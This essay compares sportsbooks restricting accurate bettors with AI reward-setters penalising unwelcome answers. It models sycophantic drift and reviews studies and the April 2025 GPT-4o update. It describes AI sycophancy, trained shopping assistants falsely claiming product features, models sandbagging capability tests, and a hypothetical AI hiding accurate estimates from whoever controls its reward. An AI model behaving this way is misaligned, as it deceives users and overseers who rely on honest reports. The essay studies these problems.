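The commission then asked for the same customers' figures as of June 2025. Most stake factors had not changed, even where closing line value had changed substantially. Sportsbooks may not review old decisions often. They may also distrust later evidence of poor betting, since a customer with a $10 maximum has little reason to try hard and some reason to bet badly on purpose. A bookmaker also loses little by leaving a harmless customer limited, whereas restoring a skilled bettor's limit could be expensive. Torrisi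 suggested several possible rules, including one requiring sportsbooks to review every limited customer by hand every six months.

The memo shows the direction of the relationship between closing line value and limits but gives no figure for its strength. It counts accounts rather than people, so a person limited at four sportsbooks counts four times. Torrisi also noted that stake factors probably depend on other things the analysis didn't examine.

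### Restrictions in Britain

*Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) reports data from Britain's Gambling Commission on a much larger group of 14,923,840 accounts that were active with some of the largest online betting firms during 2024. The firms had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons.

The firms had reduced the stake factor on 2.68% of active accounts and closed 2.23%. Rhodes inferred from the overlap that they had cut many customers' stakes before closing their accounts. The firms had blocked all betting on 0.83% of accounts without formally closing them, for example by setting the stake factor to zero.

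When firms in either place cut a stake factor, they usually cut it severely:

| Maximum stake, as a share of the default | Massachusetts, December 2024 | Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 12.7% | 22.4% |
| 1% to 49% | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| 50% to just under 100% | 17.7% | 13.5% |

(The British shares add up to 101.6%, possibly because some customers had different limits on different sports.)

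Customers were in lifetime profit on 46.78% of the restricted accounts, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. These figures imply that the firms had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of the accounts in loss. Winning customers were more than twice as likely to be restricted, but roughly nine in ten were not. Bookmakers looking for skill would be expected to leave most winners unrestricted, because most people who are ahead have been lucky. Looking for skill also explains why so many restricted accounts were in loss, since a skilled bettor can easily be behind when the bookmaker intervenes.

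The British rate of stake cuts is about four times the Massachusetts rate. The Massachusetts data request covered registered customers, while the British one covered only active accounts, so dormant accounts may lower the Massachusetts rate. Online betting in Massachusetts had also been legal for less than two years, which gave firms less time to identify customers to restrict.

Bookmakers restrict committed bettors much more often than either average suggests. In a survey by the British racing newspaper Racing Post, reported in its *Staking restrictions and account closures*, 31.8% of respondents said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts within the past year. Respondents chose to take part in a survey about betting, and many people have several accounts, so the figure is not an estimate for bettors in general. But it shows that restrictions on a small percentage of accounts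 can affect a large share of the keenest customers.

### Notices to restricted customers

British bookmakers may legally restrict customers for being good at betting. Rhodes wrote that the law gives nobody a right to have a bet accepted and that successful bettors are not a protected group, but he wants bookmakers to explain their restrictions more clearly. The law firm Wiggin, in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, predicted significant resistance if bookmakers had to disclose their reasons. It argued that withholding those reasons is not unfair, provided the bookmaker has warned customers that it might restrict them.

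France and Spain do not let bookmakers restrict individual customers' stakes, according to SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* (2025). Racing Post describes a "minimum bet" rule in Australia that lets customers place a bet large enough to win a specified amount.

In February 2026, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission approved a rule requiring sportsbooks to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them, with a specific explanation and a list of the markets affected. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that sportsbooks must send another notice each time they lower a limit further, and must also notify customers they limited before the rule existed. One operator had proposed the explanation "due to a business decision", which Commissioner Paul Brodeur called "kind of offensive".

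The rule took effect on June 1, 2026, and customers soon posted their notices online. DraftKings told one customer it had seen activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". According to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*, most of the Fanatics notices it saw described behaviour aligned with "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions". Another DraftKings customer had supposedly tried "to exploit potential latency associated with live market updates".

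In *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, Edelstein (2026) noticed that two DraftKings letters contained the same typo, "indicative of indicative of", and concluded that the company was using a template. A templated reason can still be true, but the larger problem is that the letters put customers in a category without identifying the bets that led to it. *Take It To The Limit*, from the industry newsletter Straight to the Point, reported that several recipients denied doing what the notices described.

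A sportsbook has a commercial reason to be vague about what triggers a limit, because customers who knew could avoid it. When Massachusetts sportsbooks stayed away from a public roundtable on limits in May 2024, FanDuel executive Cory Fox similarly wrote that the company had to keep its risk-management system confidential. Vixio's *Operators No-Show At Massachusetts Roundtable On Wagering Limits* quotes his letter.

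Sportsbooks may also be able to avoid the notice rule by closing accounts instead of limiting them. The website Parameter reported that some sportsbooks were closing accounts outright, and that a commission representative had confirmed that the rule covers only limits. It is unclear how many sportsbooks do this, but it could matter, since in the British figures firms had closed just over half of the accounts they restricted.

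Enforcement has begun slowly. On November 5, 2026, the commission considered a staff memo alleging that Fanatics had failed to notify 132 customers it limited between July 29 and September 7. Mullan (2026), in *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*, found no mention of a penalty in the meeting papers. The alleged violation is a failure to send notices, which is easier to prove than sending notices that are too vague.

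The commission is also trying to find out to what extent software makes these decisions. In October 2026 it asked every sportsbook to describe its use of AI and other automated systems, including partly automated ones that influence decisions about customers' accounts. *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks* (Mullan, 2026) reported that replies were voluntary and due on November 3, and that the commission had promised to keep them confidential.

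### The operators' defence

At a second Massachusetts roundtable, in September 2024, most of the sportsbook executives argued that they limit customers for how they bet, not for winning. "We are not banning customers for beating us," said Kenneth Fuchs of Caesars, as quoted in CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*. A Fanatics executive said that nearly half of the customers the company limited had been losing at the time.

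That statistic makes it plausible that Fanatics ignores results. It doesn't show that Fanatics spares accurate customers, because closing line value would also identify many skilled bettors who were temporarily behind. Whether the defence succeeds depends on which behaviour the operators object to.

**Arbitrage** means backing every outcome at different bookmakers, at prices that guarantee a profit. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on Team A, another offers 1.95 on Team B, and each team has a 50% chance of winning. A bettor who stakes $100 on A and $107.69 on B gets back $210 whoever wins, for a profit of $2.31. On average, the first bookmaker loses $5 on its bet and the second gains $2.69. Arbitrage therefore costs money only to the bookmaker whose price is too generous, and that bookmaker is really objecting to the customer taking a good price. The arbitrageur may also be losing at the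 second bookmaker while making money overall, which could explain why some limited customers have losing records.

The operators do have a point that such bets are worth little to them, though. The other bookmaker's price is public, so the first bookmaker could have found its mistake by checking that price, and it gains little information for its $5.

Operators have a better argument for restricting bettors who exploit delayed prices. In "courtsiding", someone at the stadium bets just after an important moment in the game, a second or two before the sportsbook adjusts its odds. This bettor is accurate only because the sportsbook's data arrive late, and those data will correct the price anyway, so even a sharp bookmaker has no reason to pay for the bet. According to CBS Sports, sportsbooks often respond by lowering the customer's betting limit for the rest of that game, which seems proportionate.

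A permanent limit across all markets is harder to justify on these grounds. At the roundtable, Jake List of DraftKings said that its limits are tailored to a player's specific behaviour, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.11.24 OPEN* (2024). But DraftKings told the customer accused of targeting market inefficiency that the limits applied to all its sports markets. Commissioner Eileen O'Brien asked whether sportsbooks could instead offer fewer of the in-game bets that cause the trouble. The general answer was that this would reduce their revenue and the state's tax revenue.

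"Some users may have more information than we do," said Fox of FanDuel. Those users include a team doctor who bets on an injury that the club hasn't announced. The doctor is abusing their position, and the sportsbook can reasonably refuse the bet. A fan who has watched every match in a minor league also knows more than FanDuel, but only through effort. Fox said FanDuel might handle up to 2,700 events with as many as 37,000 different bets available. FanDuel chooses to offer these bets even though it can hardly be an expert on all of them.

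The last complaint is about coordinated betting, in which a group uses many accounts to place the same bet. If the maximum bet is $1,000, twenty accounts can stake $20,000, so the maximum no longer protects the bookmaker. This is a real problem, but sportsbooks seem to worry about it only when the group bets well. Beyers recalled one bookmaker who looked forward to the football season because a famous tipster's subscribers would promptly lose their money. He also described FanDuel promoting a combination bet that 18,000 people were already making.

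A firm that judges customers by whom they resemble is likely to make mistakes. Someone who happens to bet like members of a restricted network could receive the same limit without knowing any of them. The commission's chair, Jordan Maynard, raised the possibility that sportsbooks had misidentified some people as "advantage players", and Alex Smith of Fanatics acknowledged mistakes in the company's reviews of customer accounts.

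The Massachusetts data can't show how much of the limiting is aimed at skill. Arbitrageurs and people who exploit delayed prices also beat the closing line, so limiting them would produce the same correlation as limiting good forecasters. To separate these groups, the commission would need to compare customers with similar closing line values but different betting patterns. Still, the operators' denials are hard to reconcile with what two of DraftKings' founders have said. Jason Robins, its chief executive, told investors in 2021 that "people who are doing this for profit are not the players we want", though he later said he meant true professionals.

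In June 2026, Matt Kalish, another DraftKings co-founder, argued on social media that every gambling game has a house edge, and that any operator will limit or ban a customer who systematically removes it, just as casinos ban card counters. Haralabos Voulgaris, a professional bettor, objected to the comparison (Card Player, 2026). He argued that the sportsbook sets its own prices, so someone who makes an ordinary bet at one of those prices hasn't exploited anything.

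Kalish's defence is more candid and more persuasive than the one at the roundtable. Customers who expect to win cost a soft bookmaker money, and if it had to accept their bets without limit, everyone else would probably get worse odds. But this is a reason to restrict bettors for being accurate, which makes most of the talk of suspicious behaviour unnecessary.

### How bettors hide their skill

Since bookmakers judge customers by how they bet, accurate customers try to bet like everyone else. In How Gambling Works' *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts*, a bettor recalls having three accounts limited in one week in early 2022. A friend recommended "priming", which means placing bad bets so that the sportsbook thinks the customer is a losing bettor. The friend suggested betting $100 on three baseball stars all hitting home runs, to win $5,100. Casual bettors love such combinations, and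 sportsbooks promote them because the margin compounds with each part.

Priming, or placing bad bets to look unskilled, can be cheap if the bookmaker averages a bettor's closing line value without weighting bets by stake. Suppose a bettor places ten $500 bets at prices 3% better than the closing line, then ten $10 bets at prices 3% worse. His average closing line value is zero, but leaving aside the bookmaker's margin, he expects to make $150 on the large bets and lose $3 on the small ones. If the bookmaker weighted each bet by its stake, the average would be about 2.9%. The bettor would then have to lose much more money to look unskilled, so he would prime only if he expected the account to last long enough to win it back.

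Other customers spread their bets over several accounts, including accounts in other people's names. Rhodes worries that restrictions encourage this practice, which weakens the controls bookmakers use to prevent crime, protect customers and detect match-fixing. Some customers go to illegal bookmakers instead. The journalist David Hill told the Massachusetts commissioners that operators of illegal betting sites in Costa Rica had lost a lot of American business after legalisation, and that limits at the legal sportsbooks were now driving some of it back.

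Some professional bettors imitate gambling addicts to avoid being limited. Rufus Peabody says that looking like a problem gambler is the best way to keep an account open at an American sportsbook. One professional has a program log in to his accounts between 2 and 4 every morning, so that he seems unable to sleep without checking his bets. Another requests withdrawals and then cancels them, so that he seems unable to stop gambling. If sportsbooks respond to these signals with higher limits and bonuses, they will also be giving them to real addicts.

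The newsletter's writer later qualified the accusation, and now thinks most sportsbooks probably look for customers who will lose a lot over the years rather than for addicts specifically, though many of those customers are addicts. It is also uncertain whether tricks such as logging in at 3 a.m. work, though placing bad bets definitely does.

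## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Soft bookmakers restrict accurate customers because those customers cost them money. They can do without these customers' bets because they can copy good prices from other firms. A more general claim is that whoever controls an accurate source's reward will penalise the source if its accuracy harms their interests and they can get what they need elsewhere.

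The betting industry mostly fits the comparison. Like other bookmakers, Circa loses money on accurate customers' bets, but it accepts them because it posts its prices first and has no other bookmaker's prices to copy.

Betfair is harder to explain because it is an exchange, which earns commission whoever wins, so by the claim it has little reason to penalise anyone. Yet in June 2011, according to *Information in Speculative Markets*, Betfair announced a charge of up to 60% on the future profits of customers who had made more than £250,000 over the life of their accounts, about 0.1% of its customers. The charge applied only to people who had bet in at least 1,000 markets, and Betfair ignored any single market that had produced more than half of someone's profits, so one lucky win was not enough to trigger the charge.

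Betfair may have feared that these customers were driving others away. It may also have charged the most to the people who gained the most, as any firm with few competitors is tempted to do. So the claim describes only one of the reasons for penalising accuracy. It would also be worthless if its defenders could always find an indirect loss after the event, so they need to say in advance who loses and how.

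Nobody seems to have applied this reasoning to AI systems in print. If it holds for them, users will rate an unwelcome answer lower when nothing depends on it. A founder who asks about her restaurant before investing her savings needs to hear that its chance of success is 30%. Once she has signed the lease, the same estimate may only upset her. The reasoning also implies that accuracy won't be penalized when a program scores forecasts with the Brier rule, because nobody loses anything if the forecast is right.

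### Matching the parts

In this comparison, the AI system is the bettor and the reward-setter is the bookmaker. A reward-setter is anyone whose choices affect the system's reward or how much people use it, including users, graders and deployers.

| Betting | AI |
|---|---|
| Bettor | AI system |
| Bookmaker | Reward-setter |
| Stake factor | Size of the reward, or amount of use |
| Closing line | Early proxy for the truth |
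| Result of the match | Eventual outcome, if there is one |

The stake factor is an imperfect match because multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which answer earns the most. A bettor whose maximum stake falls to a twentieth of the default should still back the same team with less money. Betfair's charge works similarly. If it falls on net profit, a customer who expects to make 3 cents on the dollar keeps 1.2 cents, so the bet is still worth making. A penalty distorts answers when its size depends on the answer given. Bettors have a reason to place bad bets only because good bets may lower their future limits.

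Soft bookmakers use the closing line to find accurate customers and get rid of them. An AI developer could use a similar signal to reward accuracy before the outcome is known. For example, it could compare a model's forecast of an election with the price on a prediction market the day before the vote.

Many questions have no market. For these, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a Bayesian truth serum, which rewards an answer for being more common in a group of responses than the predictions given with those responses. If the other responses are truthful and some further assumptions hold, an honest answer scores zero and, once the group is large enough, an answer that repeats the user's view scores below zero, though only on average over many questions and not on each one. The signal is weaker than a good closing line in one respect, since responses from a single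 model are likely to share its mistakes, while bettors can profit from correcting each other's.

### A simple model of drift

Let *p* be the system's honest probability, *u* the probability the user believes and *r* the one the system reports. Suppose its reward falls as

(*r* − *p*)² + *w*(*r* − *u*)²

rises. The part before the plus sign is the cost of departing from the honest probability, and the rest is the cost of disagreeing with the user. The approval weight, *w*, sets how much disagreement matters relative to accuracy. A developer can't observe *p*, but it can use the Brier score, whose expected value is (*r* − *p*)² plus a constant that the report doesn't affect.

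The reward is highest where the slope of this expression is zero:

2(*r* − *p*) + 2*w*(*r* − *u*) = 0, so *r* = (*p* + *wu*)/(1 + *w*).

The best report lies a fraction *w*/(1 + *w*) of the way from the honest probability *p* to the user's belief *u*, where *w* is the approval weight. If the honest probability is 50%, the user believes 80% and the approval weight is 0.5, the system reports 60%. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.26.

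| Approval weight | Report | Added to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.04 |

Any positive weight on approval shifts the probability the system reports, because a small first step away from the true probability barely reduces accuracy. The small loss also makes the error hard to detect from outcomes. If the system assigns 60% to an event with a 50% chance, its Brier score is worse by 0.11 if the event doesn't happen and better by 0.09 if it does. The average loss of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.1 per forecast, so it takes about (2 × 0.1/0.01)² = 400 independent forecasts for that loss to be two standard errors above zero. It is much quicker to ask the same question twice, once as a hopeful user and once as a doubtful one, and see whether the answer changes.

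With a fixed approval weight, the report shifts once and stays there. It keeps drifting if the weight rises, or if each report becomes the starting point for the next. The second case could occur when a developer trains a model on its own earlier answers, or in a long conversation where the model builds on what it has already said. In the example, the reports would then go from 60% to 66.7% to 71.1% and approach 80%.

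### The same formula in newspapers

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) derives this weighted average for a newspaper with no competitors. In the model, readers dislike slanted reporting but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. The newspaper's data take the place of *p*, and *w* is how strongly readers dislike unwelcome news relative to slant.

Competition doesn't reduce slant if all readers share a belief. In the model, a second newspaper drives the price to zero, but both papers slant the news exactly as much as the monopolist did. Competition between AI developers could likewise make chatbots cheaper without making them more honest.

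When readers disagree, two competing newspapers slant in opposite directions, and someone who reads both can learn the facts that each leaves out. Chatbots may remove this safeguard because they can slant each answer towards whoever is asking. A founder who consulted two sycophantic chatbots about her restaurant would probably get the same slant from both.

Readers seem to want both accuracy and confirmation. For *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2023), researchers told American voters how *The Boston Herald* had covered an official report, then offered them a newsletter of its articles. Some voters learned that the paper had quoted a statistic awkward for each party, others that it had quoted only one of the two. Evidence of a right-wing slant cut sign-ups among Biden voters by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1%, and had almost no effect on Trump voters. Evidence of a left-wing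 slant cut sign-ups among Trump voters by 5.2 points, while the fall among Biden voters was small enough to be due to chance.

Chopra and colleagues estimated that the two motives were about equally important, which would correspond very roughly to an approval weight of 1. But choosing a newsletter differs from rating an answer, so for AI users this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

### Estimating the approval weight

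The drift model predicts that a system's report will move by *w*/(1 + *w*) for each unit of change in the user's belief. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured almost exactly this slope in 18 models. They used 349 claims, such as one that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed, and generated 32 prompts about each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Other models then judged how strongly each prompt and answer supported the claim by estimating what someone expressing that view would pay for a bet returning $1 if the claim was true.

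The Pander Score is the slope multiplied by 100. Botas and colleagues calculate it in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which makes changes near 0% and 100% count for more. The weighted average has the same form in log-odds if the penalties are squared distances on that scale.

In ordinary conversation, the scores ranged from −4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +35 for Grok-4-1-fast. A score of 35 implies an approval weight of about 0.54, close to the weight in the example. A score of −4 means the model leaned slightly against the user.

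All 18 models scored higher when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted. In an example from Botas and colleagues, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. On tasks where the truth mattered, scores ranged from +12 to +84, which implies approval weights from 0.14 to more than 5. The exact figures depend on the judges, because one of the two judging models, used alone, scored these tasks 6 to 34 points higher than the other.

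These weights describe behaviour. A model with a score of 35 acts as if approval made up about a third of its reward, but the score doesn't establish whether approval in training caused that behaviour.

### What the model leaves out

A user's belief can be evidence. The founder who puts her chances at 80% may know about a cheap lease, so an honest forecaster might move from 50% to 55% on hearing her view. Only movement beyond 55% would be sycophantic. The Pander Score excludes prompts that contain new evidence, but a model may still treat a bare opinion as evidence.

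Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to users largely because they give too much weight to any claim they read. They took multiple-choice questions that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases.

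That result is evidence against the idea that the models were adjusting their answers to please a particular reader. But rewarding approval could still have caused the habit, because a model trained that way could become inclined to agree in general, even when the user isn't reading.

*BASIL* (2025) offers a way to isolate the effect of the user by comparing the probabilities a model gives when the prompt mentions nobody's belief, a third party's belief, and the user's belief. If these were 50%, 55% and 62%, only the last 7 points would come from the belief being the user's own. Shapira and colleagues found that models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

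A low approval weight can also be a sign of stubbornness. In another of their tests, which included correct suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

The drift model also moves every answer by the same fraction, however confident the system is. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reach a more plausible result by modelling how training changes the frequency of agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *a*, and agreeing answers earn *g* more reward on average than correcting ones. Light training then changes the probability of agreement by about

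β × *a*(1 − *a*) × *g*,

where β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. With β at 0.1 and *g* at 1, a model that agreed half the time would agree 2.5 percentage points more often, while one that agreed 1% of the time would barely change. If correcting answers earn more, *g* is negative and training makes the model less sycophantic.

The drift model holds the user's belief fixed, whereas *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models how sycophancy changes it. If the founder hears 60% and lowers her own estimate from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 56.7% for her next question. If she hears only that her plan is promising, she may become more confident, which would raise the next answer further.

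### Where bettors and AI systems differ

A bettor restricted by a bookmaker keeps his skill and can use it elsewhere, as Kyrollos did at the Hard Rock, whereas training changes the AI system itself. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small open models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant was given private information about whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the rate of claims that it was there rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after training for one of the models, Llama-3-8b. When the assistant had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

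The researchers also estimated the models' internal beliefs from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers. Training changed these beliefs less than it changed the models' claims. In terms of the drift model, it moved *r* much more than *p*. The experiment shows that a reward for pleasing people can damage a model's honesty more than its knowledge. These models are old and weak by current standards, so newer ones may respond differently. A deployer that replaces a model instead of retraining it is closer to a bookmaker, because the rejected model doesn't change.

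A bookmaker and a bettor are opponents, but a user benefits when an AI system is accurate. The founder who hears 30% may be disappointed, but she can change her plan or keep her savings. If she marks the answer down, she penalises something that helps her, whereas a soft bookmaker that limits a winner protects its profit.

The claim can still apply to users because they usually rate an answer long before they benefit from it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that people's ratings of an assistant may not match how helpful or reliable it is. Users may also penalise accuracy by mistake. Someone who wants only the truth but holds a false belief will think a correct answer is wrong, because they judge it against that belief as a bookmaker judges a bet against the closing line.

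Companies that deploy AI may have more in common with soft bookmakers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it increases engagement. If so, a company could lose revenue by giving accurate answers, even though its customers would be better off. It could also keep an accurate model for its own decisions and sell an agreeable one, much as a soft bookmaker uses accurate bettors to set its prices while profiting from others.

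A football bet settles within hours, and bookmakers can check the accuracy of closing odds against millions of results. The founder's question takes five years to settle. If she asks whether she should leave her job to open the restaurant, no outcome will settle it, because nobody will see what would have happened if she had stayed. A developer can still invent a proxy for the right answer, but can't check it against results.

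Kaunitz and colleagues saw that bookmakers were limiting their bets and realised that the limits were probably not random, so the remaining bets were no longer a fair test of the strategy. AI developers could face a similar problem if users who dislike accurate answers leave, because later ratings would come only from the people who stayed.

When a rater marks down an accurate answer, the training algorithm adjusts the language model's internal settings, and the next version answers differently. A bettor who has been limited can complain to a regulator or find another bookmaker, but the model is not notified of the low rating and has no comparable chance to respond.

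### Could an AI system disguise its skill?

Some bettors deliberately place bad bets to keep their accounts. Krackomberger, one of those who can't bear to, told Yardbarker that he would rather find a bettor who loses a lot, bet through that person's account and split the proceeds. In both cases, the bettor remains accurate but hides it from the bookmaker so that he can keep profiting.

A hypothetical AI counterpart would tell whoever controls its reward what they want to hear, while keeping an accurate estimate to use where that person couldn't see it. The shopping assistants fit part of this description, since their claims moved further from the facts than their internal beliefs did. But nothing in that experiment suggests they were hiding their knowledge to use it later, and a model can learn to say what earns a reward without any such plan. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reviews separate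 evidence that some models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, but doing badly on a test is different from telling a user what they want to hear.

If models disguised their accuracy to please users, they should become more accurate when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues found little sign of this in their private-grader test. The test was incomplete, though, because the researchers told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count towards their score, which removed the incentive to hide anything. A better experiment would be to tell a model that the user's rating determines its score on some questions and accuracy determines it on others, then check whether the user's false beliefs affect its answers only when the user's rating counts.

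## Whether users mark down accurate answers they dislike

A chatbot might tell a restaurant founder that her business has a 30% chance of lasting five years. She could click thumbs-down in annoyance but still use the chatbot again the next day and decide not to sign the lease. Her rating may feed into training and her return is worth money to the company, but the answer has helped her only if it improves her decision about the lease.

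### Ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

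In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed HH-RLHF again, along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment uses raters in five countries. The researchers used a language model to score how far each answer challenged or validated the user.

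| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. Cases where the user is wrong are a better test, and there the datasets conflict. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23 percentage points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but 2 points lower in Community Alignment.

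If people penalise accuracy only when it doesn't help them, their preference for agreement should shrink as the stakes rise. It did in HH-RLHF, where the gap between wins and losses fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3. The HH-RLHF raters were only playing the part of the user, so the result that contradicts the prediction comes from the people more likely to have had something at stake. However, "stakes" here describes the claim, and a Chatbot Arena voter may not have planned to act on the answer.

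Myra Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants for the *Science* version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in March 2026. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and trusted their source more.

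In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they were right to give that chatbot a low rating. The study had no neutral group because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

In one study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed three policy questions with a version of GPT-5.4-mini. Some used a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. In a separate factual test where a simulated user repeatedly pushed back, this version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. Yet participants rated it lower than the ordinary model on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and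 0.52 for trust.

That penalty is substantial, but it may not be for accuracy. The discussions covered questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by recruiting people who hold a checkable false belief, having the AI correct some and agree with the rest in the same friendly tone, and comparing the ratings.

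### Coming back

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, on average, than people who had talked to the critical model.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

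The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations each. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Chatbot users felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew fastest in the sycophantic group, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

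Whether people return to a chatbot is stronger evidence than whether they say they will. Participants in the three-week study dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had, but the researchers were paying them to stay. In the policy discussions, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first assistant than with the ordinary one, but they exchanged about as many messages with it (3.6 per discussion compared with 3.4).

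Returning to a chatbot can also change its answers, because many chatbots store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have objected. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to a different invented user. A long passage of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly, so length alone can't explain the effect. Users who return because a chatbot agrees with them may therefore find that it agrees even more often.

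### Acting on the advice

People can be influenced by advice they rate poorly. In Cheng and colleagues' three experiments, willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28%, 21% and 10% lower after sycophantic replies than after critical ones. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. There was no neutral group, so we cannot know how much of the difference came from criticism encouraging apologies and how much from endorsement discouraging them.

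In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were more inclined to act on advice from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral or challenging ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody. Their result is compatible with Cheng's, since it is easy to follow advice to do what you already wanted.

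People became less confident of their opinion after 13.9% of policy discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary assistant, but they changed their opinion about equally often. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after getting feedback. Those advised by the accuracy-first assistant added an average of 15 words, compared with 7 for those advised by a mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were about equally good.

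A developer that trains on ratings would see that people liked the critical replies less, but not that more of them apologised.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows what can happen when a company uses such ratings in training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

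OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

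In the drift model, this amounts to an accidental increase in the approval weight. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because neither account gives results from removing only the thumbs data. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

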